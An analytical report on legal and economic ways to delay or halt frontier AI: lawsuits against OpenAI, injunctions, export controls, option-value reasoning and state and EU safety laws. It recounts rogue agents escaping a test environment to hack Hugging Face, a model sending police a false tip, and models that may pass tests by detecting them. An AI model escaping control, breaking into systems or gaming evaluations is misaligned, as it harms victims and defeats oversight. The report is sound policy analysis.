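A more serious obstacle is that a danger to everyone may not give any one person the right to sue. The court that dismissed *Sancho* has since heard such a case against OpenAI. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident, sued in 2025 to keep the company's products out of the state until it adopted certain safety measures. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI itself had called for these measures. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's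 *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also said that Hunt was really complaining about policy, which a court could not settle without weighing the interests of society as a whole.

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that Hunt lacked standing because his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. The judge let him rewrite most of his claims. When he renewed his request for a restraining order that October, the court told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

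People can sometimes sue over a risk that everybody shares. The Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change in 2007, partly because it was a state and partly because it was already losing some of its coast to the sea. Someone suing over AI risk would likewise have a better chance if some harm had already happened and they had a special right to complain about it.

### LASST v. OpenAI

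On 29 September 2026, a New York nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the harm from the Hugging Face breach. CNBC thought the suit was the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for what its rogue systems had done, according to *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026).

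LASST says that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing someone's computer system without permission or causing someone else to. OpenAI's obvious defense is that nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". As evidence, LASST points out that OpenAI had switched off the filters meant to stop its models from risky hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before agents began using leaked credentials to get at Hugging Face's private data.

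LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which came into force on 1 January 2026. If someone sues a company that developed, modified or used an AI system over harm the system allegedly caused, the company may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Companies might otherwise have used this defence after every breakout. But the company can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and LASST still has to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew about the access or chose not to know.

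The section also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents didn't hack LASST. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, and the computer crime law would let it sue as the owner of the machines. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that he went ahead because Hugging Face was doing nothing, which he attributed to "structural reasons".

LASST therefore brought its claim under a different statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over a business practice that breaks some other law if they lost money or property because of it. LASST says it meets this test because its staff put aside dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about the breach. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A federal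 court would probably have turned LASST away, because the US Supreme Court said in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

The group has asked for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing such access, whether directly or through AI agents. It is not seeking damages. An OpenAI spokesman called the suit "completely without merit". As of early December 2026 there was no reported ruling.

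Such an order would add less protection than it might seem to. The law already forbids unauthorised access, so the order would mainly put OpenAI at risk of contempt of court if it happened again. OpenAI would breach the order only if it acted knowingly, and in July the company took days to find out what its agents had done. Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop AI. It might, but it would work through fear of a later penalty, much as damages do. An order to keep test machines off the internet, or to stop a test whenever a security tool raised an alarm, would do more to prevent a second breach.

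### Asking a judge to halt frontier AI

Two other lawsuits ask for much more. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing its models further without safeguards approved by a third party, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The state argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a traditional label for something that endangers the whole community, such as a polluted well. A state attorney general is well suited to bring such a claim, so Florida avoids most of the trouble that Hunt had.

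On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Like LASST, they are suing under the Unfair Competition Law and say they had to divert resources from other work.

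Both suits cite warnings from within the AI industry. Florida cites Paul Christiano, who said on joining OpenAI's board in September that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The nonprofits cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites Anthropic's warning, in its stock market listing documents, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. For a claimant, this is a very clear admission that money would be no remedy.

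It is less help in showing that a catastrophe is likely. Under *Winter*, Christiano's "meaningful risk" is only a possibility. Amodei's 25% is far above anything the collider's critics could cite, but it covers the whole future of AI rather than any one company's next model. A judge might reasonably ask how much an order would reduce that risk, since the defendants' rivals abroad would carry on, just as CERN would have done whatever the Hawaii court ordered the US government to do.

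It is much easier to prove that further small hacks are likely. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, although most of those investigated so far were not known to have done any real-world harm. A court could easily conclude that more break-ins are likely. That finding would justify an order against break-ins, but claimants who want a freeze on all new models have to prove a larger danger.

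The practices the nonprofits object to would also be hard to police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five, including the development of artificial general intelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI systems. An injunction has to make clear what a company may not do. Since AI already writes much of the developers' code, a judge would have to say which uses of AI count as self-improvement.

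OpenAI told Florida that it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry. By then, it had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause came before the motion for an injunction, so the motion can't have caused it, though Florida's original lawsuit might have played some part. The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it.

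### Export controls and a disclosure order

The US government has acted faster than that without going to court. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends particular goods or technology abroad, and it can impose the requirement on a single company by letter. The department doesn't have to persuade a judge that irreparable harm is likely, or show an injury of its own.

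An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that the government now has a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal is the clearest sign that an American authority can quickly take a frontier model away from its users.

Officials' freedom from the courts is also the main objection to this approach. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Officials could use this power against a company that had annoyed them, or to help a competitor, and the company would have trouble getting a judge to review their reasons. Legislators wrote export law to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so it gives developers little guidance on making a model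 safe. A withdrawal would also have no effect on a model whose weights the developer had already published.

In October the White House ordered the disclosure of rogue-agent incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and the EU's AI Office also sent both companies questions, according to Bot Mutiny. An official or state attorney general who knows about a pattern of small escapes can act before a large one. But a company can disclose only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

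### Who could have stopped the July breach?

According to LASST's complaint, OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. That left time for a court or the Commerce Department to act. The San Francisco court took about a week to deal with the alleged stalker's account, and the department could have sent a letter in less.

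But the people who could have acted didn't know about the danger. Hugging Face would have had the best claim to an injunction, and it didn't know that another company's agents were about to attack it. The Commerce Department had the power to intervene, but for most of June it was keeping two of Anthropic's models off the market while the danger was growing at OpenAI. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, and the staff who saw part of it let the test continue. An outsider who only suspected trouble would have had roughly the same case as Wagner and Sancho, a frightening theory without proof.

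After the attack began, it was too late for a court to do much. According to OpenAI's technical report, which the complaint quotes, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of its servers.

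## When does irreversibility justify acting before there is proof?

A judge who follows *Winter* won't stop a project just because it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. Economists have argued since 1974 that stopping it can still be the better choice, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, because waiting preserves a choice that an irreversible act eliminates.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this argument for decisions about wild land. Suppose a government could flood a valley for a reservoir but doesn't know how much people will value the valley in future. If it leaves the valley alone, it can still flood it later, but if it floods the valley and people turn out to care a great deal, it can't undo the damage. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value that a planner will miss by comparing only the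 average costs and benefits of flooding it today. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect: waiting is worth more when an act is permanent and waiting will bring information.

### Releasing a model now or later

Suppose a developer could release an AI model now or one period later. A safe model produces benefits of 10 now and 10 later, perhaps in billions of dollars. The model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, in which case it produces a benefit of 10 now and an irreversible loss of 150 later. If the developer waits, it will learn from tests whether the model is safe.

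> Release now: 10 + (90% × 10) − (10% × 150) = 10 + 9 − 15 = 4
>
> Wait: 0 + (90% × 10) = 9

Releasing the model now is better than never releasing it, since 4 is more than 0. But waiting is better still, because it costs 10 in lost benefits and avoids an expected loss of 15. Changing a single assumption can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 |
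| The developer can withdraw an unsafe model in time | 19 | 9 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 4 | 0 |
| The first-period benefit is 16 instead of 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the developer can withdraw an unsafe model before it does any harm, waiting avoids no loss. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble one period later, but without the first-period benefit of 10. The gamble is then worth 9 − 15 = −6, so the developer would never release the model and would end up with 0. If the first-period benefit is more than 15, it outweighs the expected loss.

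Delay is therefore justified only if the harm would be irreversible, some learning would happen during the delay, and the losses from waiting would be tolerable. The OECD lists similar conditions for cost-benefit analysis in general: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

In practice, people may be able to reverse some of the harm and learn some of what they need to know. If the developer has more than a one in three chance of withdrawing an unsafe model in time, it should release the model now. If its tests sometimes miss an unsafe model, waiting is better only when they catch more than two-thirds of such models. That standard could be hard to meet for frontier models, since some might behave well only because they detect that they are being tested. The developer also has to act on what it learns, but OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the warning in June.

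A delay can also be useful without revealing anything, if the developer spends it making the model safer. If one period of safety work would fix 70% of unsafe models, waiting would be worth 5.2, slightly more than releasing now, even if nobody could tell which models were still unsafe.

These calculations include everyone's losses, but a developer may count only its own. If it expects to pay only 50 of the 150, releasing now is worth 14 to it, while waiting is still worth 9. It would wait only if it expected to pay more than 100. A developer may therefore need a legal duty to wait, even if it fully understands the danger.

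### The precautionary principle

In 1992, governments adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under its Principle 15, when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is probably the best-known version of the precautionary principle.

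Principle 15 rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require a ban on anything or specify how likely a threat has to be. It isn't binding, and it concerns the environment, so it places no duty on an AI developer. Some national laws have more force. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that US federal agencies must describe any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve. Courts require them to do so early enough to affect the decision.

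In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2006) had already tried to make the principle more exact. He proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An investor does something similar when she buys land with gold that costs too much to mine today, so that she can mine it if costs fall. A government that delays an AI model's release gives up some benefits for the chance to stop it if tests go badly. Sunstein proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harms, that regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

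In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he later described the price of the option as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information arrives. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 9 and releasing now is worth 4, so the ability to wait is worth at most 5. Economists call this difference the Dixit–Pindyck option value. They also use the quasi-option value, which is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example it is 9, because waiting is worth 9 with learning and 0 without it. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two are related. A government that confused them could give up more for a delay than it is worth.

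Sunstein sums up the precautionary attitude as "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". The phrases can be confusing when applied to AI, because the government acts by making the developer of a new model wait. In climate policy, by contrast, waiting meant that countries kept emitting greenhouse gases while scientists did more research.

Sunstein also thinks people mean two different things when they call a loss irreversible. They may mean that it removes options they might want later, which is the economists' point, or that what they would lose is unlike anything else, as with an extinct species. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. Someone who cares mainly about the second might object to putting a price of $10 million on each life, however useful the figure is for comparing policies. But Sunstein doesn't think uniqueness alone is enough to decide how much precaution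 to take.

### What a delay could cost

Sunstein admits that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. If a company starts drilling for oil in Alaska five years late, nobody can go back and use the oil in those five years. This kind of irreversibility matters much more if delaying AI postpones a cure for a disease.

About 60 million people die each year. If a new generation of AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would cost six million lives. There are about eight billion people alive, so a 0.075% chance of human extinction has the same expected toll. On these figures, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If it reduced the chance by less, or taught nobody anything, it would kill more people than it saved. (Counting years of life instead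 of lives would probably favour the delay, since many of the people who die each year are old and extinction would kill children too.)

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, his answer is 33%. If the value of extra income falls faster than that, his answer is 2% or less, because another television adds little to a rich person's life compared with what they would lose by dying. But if AI also halved death rates, Jones finds that even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

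These figures compare developing AI with never developing it, so they are weaker evidence against delay than they seem. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, point out that Jones's model doesn't include learning about the risk over time. In the two-period example, releasing the model now is also better than never releasing it, but waiting is better than both. Someone could accept Jones's 25% and still favour a year of testing that would bring the risk down to 20%.

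Jones's reasoning about cancer also treats extinction as a very large number of individual deaths. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a utilitarian who counts future people equally should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This would justify almost any delay that makes extinction less likely. A cancer patient who would die during the delay could reasonably object that the people it protects don't exist yet. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is about how much weight to give future people.

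A government can justify considerable spending on safety without settling that question. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to deal with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger would arrive within 20 years, the country could justify spending 5% of its output every year to remove it, depending on how well the spending worked. In the published version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight given to future generations. A delay costing $20 billion would be a small expense by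 comparison, provided that it reduces the risk.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by a probability can justify almost any precaution. Using the earlier figure of $80,000 trillion for the cost of extinction, a one in a billion chance gives an expected loss of $80 million, and a one in a million chance gives $80 billion. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell these two probabilities apart, so a campaigner could make a delay look a thousand times more valuable by choosing a different guess.

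Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for a victim's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet. Most people would keep the wallet, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the arithmetic.

One reply is that tiny probabilities exist on both sides. More capable AI might have a one in a million chance of stopping a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, in which case delaying it also has an expected cost of $80 billion. If people can invent such chances for any policy, they don't help anyone choose between policies. It is reasonable to set a risk aside until someone can explain how the harm would happen, as Germany's Constitutional Court required in the collider case.

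The better-known estimates of AI risk are also far from minute. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put the existential risk at about 10%. That figure covers AI in general, so it does not apply to each new model. But if the risk were spread evenly over 200 models, each would still have about a 0.05% chance of causing extinction, for an expected loss of $40 trillion per model. The survey could be badly wrong, and experts may overrate the importance of their subject. Its estimate would have to be hundreds of times too high, however, before the argument for caution depended on the tiny probabilities that the mugger exploits.

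### When to plan for the worst

When nobody can agree on the probabilities, a government might compare policies only by their worst possible outcomes and choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

Maximin leads to absurd choices if it is applied to every decision. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the better job she has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York. Even that isn't clear, because she could also be run over there. Sunstein makes the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He says there are risks on every side, so anyone who tries to guard against all of them will end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". He does not object to weaker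 versions such as Principle 15.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to choose the least bad worst case if:

1. people have no reliable information about the probabilities;
2. they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
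3. the other options could have outcomes that they can't accept;
4. the outcomes under discussion are realistic.

Harsanyi's example does not meet these conditions. The New Yorker knows that flying is very safe and cares a great deal about having a better job, so she should fly. The fourth condition, which Gardiner added to those he took from Rawls, excludes the mugger.

It is harder to say whether frontier AI meets these conditions. Estimates of the risk vary so much that the first condition is at least partly met, and after the events of 2026 it would be hard to call loss of control unrealistic. The second condition is the most doubtful. A healthy person with a good income might not mind waiting ten years for better AI, but someone with motor neurone disease would. The cautious option also may not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because if one country stopped developing AI, a less careful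 one might build the same systems, and the worst case would be just as bad.

The conditions fit small precautions better than an indefinite halt. Running a dangerous test offline, for example, places little burden on a developer and deprives no one of a cure, so a government could reasonably require it without an agreed estimate of the risk. To justify halting all frontier AI for decades, a government would have to show that the benefits were worth giving up and that other countries would stop too.

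### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have built more detailed versions of the two-period example for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman model a technology that spreads through the economy one sector at a time. They assume a 20% chance that it will lead to a disaster, which would take an average of 20 years to arrive. If the disaster happened, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The damage in each sector would be between one and five times the sector's output.

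Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. On these assumptions, the estimated chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up. If AI raises the growth rate from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and the formula implies that no sector should start adopting it for roughly the first 18 years.

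Surprisingly, if AI raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The damage in the model increases with the technology's abilities, so a technology that improves faster can do more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, and a short delay at the start makes little difference to those. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the damage is large. In sectors where AI would do less damage than the value of what it produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

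Private companies in the model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with one of the most harmful uses. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. If that is impractical, the government can still do some good by holding AI back only in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

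The 40-year figure is best taken as an illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so nobody is following the slow path. Their most questionable assumption is that the danger will eventually become apparent even if nobody uses the technology.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes instead that people find out about harms by using AI in the real world. He gives the example of a social media algorithm that is harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once everybody uses it, an effect that a laboratory test would miss.

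Suppose a product has benefits of 10 a year and a 25% chance of doing 42 of damage a year. It is expected to lose 0.5 in its first year, but a year of full use would reveal whether it is harmful. If the regulator could then withdraw it, the two years together would be worth −0.5 + (75% × 10) = 7, so the regulator should allow it at once rather than ban it. If nobody could withdraw it, a full release would be worth −1. Releasing it to half of the public would still be worth 1.25, because in Gans's model this gives the regulator half the chance of spotting the harm while committing only half of the public.

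The following table compares the best adoption rate in Gans's model with the rate if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more about it, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI in the real world | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
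| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans reaches the same general conclusion in the version published in 2025. His argument is a good one for releasing ordinary AI products early and watching what happens. It is much weaker for catastrophic harm, because it assumes that damage grows in proportion to use. Halving the number of users doesn't halve the damage if a single user could start a pandemic with the model. Laboratory tests aren't always a safe alternative either, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

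*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that after-the-fact remedies, especially liability, outperform ex ante restrictions in many scenarios. This makes sense if researchers can't know which technologies are harmful until they have tried them. But the advantage may not extend to a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. It recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were expanding the technology itself, using only what it knows. It then raises the cap more quickly or more slowly as evidence comes in, and the company may expand more slowly than the cap allows.

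The economists prove that this policy gives the best possible guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. In their model, the company gains more than society does from success, or loses less from failure, so it is always more eager than society to expand. If it still stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint. On average, the regulator does at least as well as if it ran the technology itself. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

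A tax on risk works less well when companies disagree about how dangerous AI is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that the regulator can't set the right tax because it can't see what each developer believes. A developer that thinks its model is almost harmless will respond to the tax differently from one that is worried. The paper proposes that the regulator decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial first, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. That would work well for a system that can do only limited harm during the trial.

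The best-known call for a delay was a 2023 open letter, signed by many prominent people, that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that a pause would have been premature, because later models did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face breach. The breach was small enough that they could still be right, but three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence either way.

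They do not say where the speed limit should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it. The regulator can adjust the limit only in response to evidence it has, so a company that withheld worrying test results could continue at the same speed unless the law required it to report them.

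## Which AI laws impose duties before harm occurs?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers, before any harm occurs, to take certain precautions and disclose some of what they know. Regulators need this information to slow a developer down. Of these laws, only the EU's lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

### Six kinds of duty

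Suppose a developer is ten days from releasing a model when a test shows that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. What happens next depends partly on the duties the law already imposes.

The least demanding duty is to disclose plans. The developer publishes how it looks for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. It can still release the model, but if somebody later uses it to make the virus, the victims' lawyers can compare what the company did with what it promised. This makes it easier to trace the harm to a defendant at fault, provided the courts still function.

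Requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities makes it more likely that someone notices the problem in time. The developer in the example knows about the virus only because it ran the test, and a company that expects bad results may prefer not to test. But testing doesn't stop a release unless the law also requires the developer to hold back a model that fails.

The duty to secure a model requires the developer to guard its weights against thieves. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the only protection is to prevent the theft. The duty has no effect if the developer chooses to publish the weights.

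Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they can prevent only later failures. They can still help officials learn from a near miss. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet around the end of May, and a report to an official then would have left several weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face.

Being able to shut a model down makes a loss of control easier to reverse. But a shutdown works only on machines the developer controls, and only if somebody notices the problem and decides to act.

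A duty to obtain approval is the only one of the six that stops a release by default. The developer must show its results to an official or an accredited tester and wait for approval. This doesn't depend on a living claimant, a working court or a solvent company, so it most directly addresses harms that would leave nobody able to sue. A power to order a recall is weaker because officials use it after the release, when the harm may already have happened or others may have copied the weights.

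### The four laws

The table shows the laws as of early December 2026. The laws measure a model's size by the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train it. (10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.) The American laws put most of their duties on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty | Status |
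|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The Commission can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
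| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments by release, report critical incidents within 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, but with reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
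| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly meaning abilities that could cause serious harm across the EU. Kierans and colleagues explain that the act presumes a model has such abilities if it was trained using more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its autonomy and how many businesses use it.

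Article 55 of the act requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that store it.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the act. Companies that refuse to sign it must show in some other way that they comply. When the code came out in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

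A signatory decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that limit, the signatory must reduce the risk before going ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. In the virus example, a signatory whose limit ruled out this kind of help would have to hold the model back. That would prevent harm rather than just document it, although the signatory sets its own limit and is the first to judge whether the model exceeds it.

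The Commission doesn't approve models beforehand, and a signatory can normally wait until the day of release to submit its full risk report. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation, but less than a tenth of the $20 billion cost of delay in the earlier example. A company that defied a recall would probably worry more about its other business in Europe than about the fine.

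The Commission's powers over a model that a company uses only internally are less clear. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although the code asks signatories to assess risks during development too. Kierans and colleagues argue that the danger can begin during training, when a model may become able to deceive people or get around safety measures. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into line with the act.

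### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results, protects its model weights, and manages the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

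The act lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer write the rules. If the framework rules out releasing a model that helps amateurs make viruses, then releasing one is a violation. But if it only commits the developer to considering further safeguards, the developer can comply by considering them and still release the model on schedule. A developer that finds its framework too strict can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it can wait until it releases the model, so the state may learn of the danger no earlier than people who might misuse the model.

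The fines are too small to change a decision when billions of dollars are at stake. A developer that broke its own framework to avoid a delay costing $20 billion would risk a $1 million fine, or 0.005% of what it saved.

SB 53 therefore works mainly by producing evidence, which could matter in a negligence case because American courts consider what a reasonable company would have done, not just what most companies do. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling against a tugboat operator whose boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none either, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could similarly compare a developer's precautions with those in its rivals' published frameworks and find it careless for omitting an inexpensive one. The prospect of such a ruling might make the developer more careful, but not about harms so severe that no court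 would be left to hear the case.

New York nearly adopted a stronger law. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators approved in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with text from California's law. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

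Some differences from California's law remained. The text that went to the New York State Senate (2026) in January requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, whereas California's law requires them to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the scheme. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this office can write rules, which might allow it to demand more from developers with vague frameworks. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York left out California's protection for whistleblowers. This matters because an employee who sees a dangerous test continue may be the only person able and willing to tell an official.

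Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same core template as the other two states' laws. Its main addition is the yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, the auditor can read unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. A developer could also release several models between audits.

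From 2027, the same text bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence requirement, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### An incident that California's law missed

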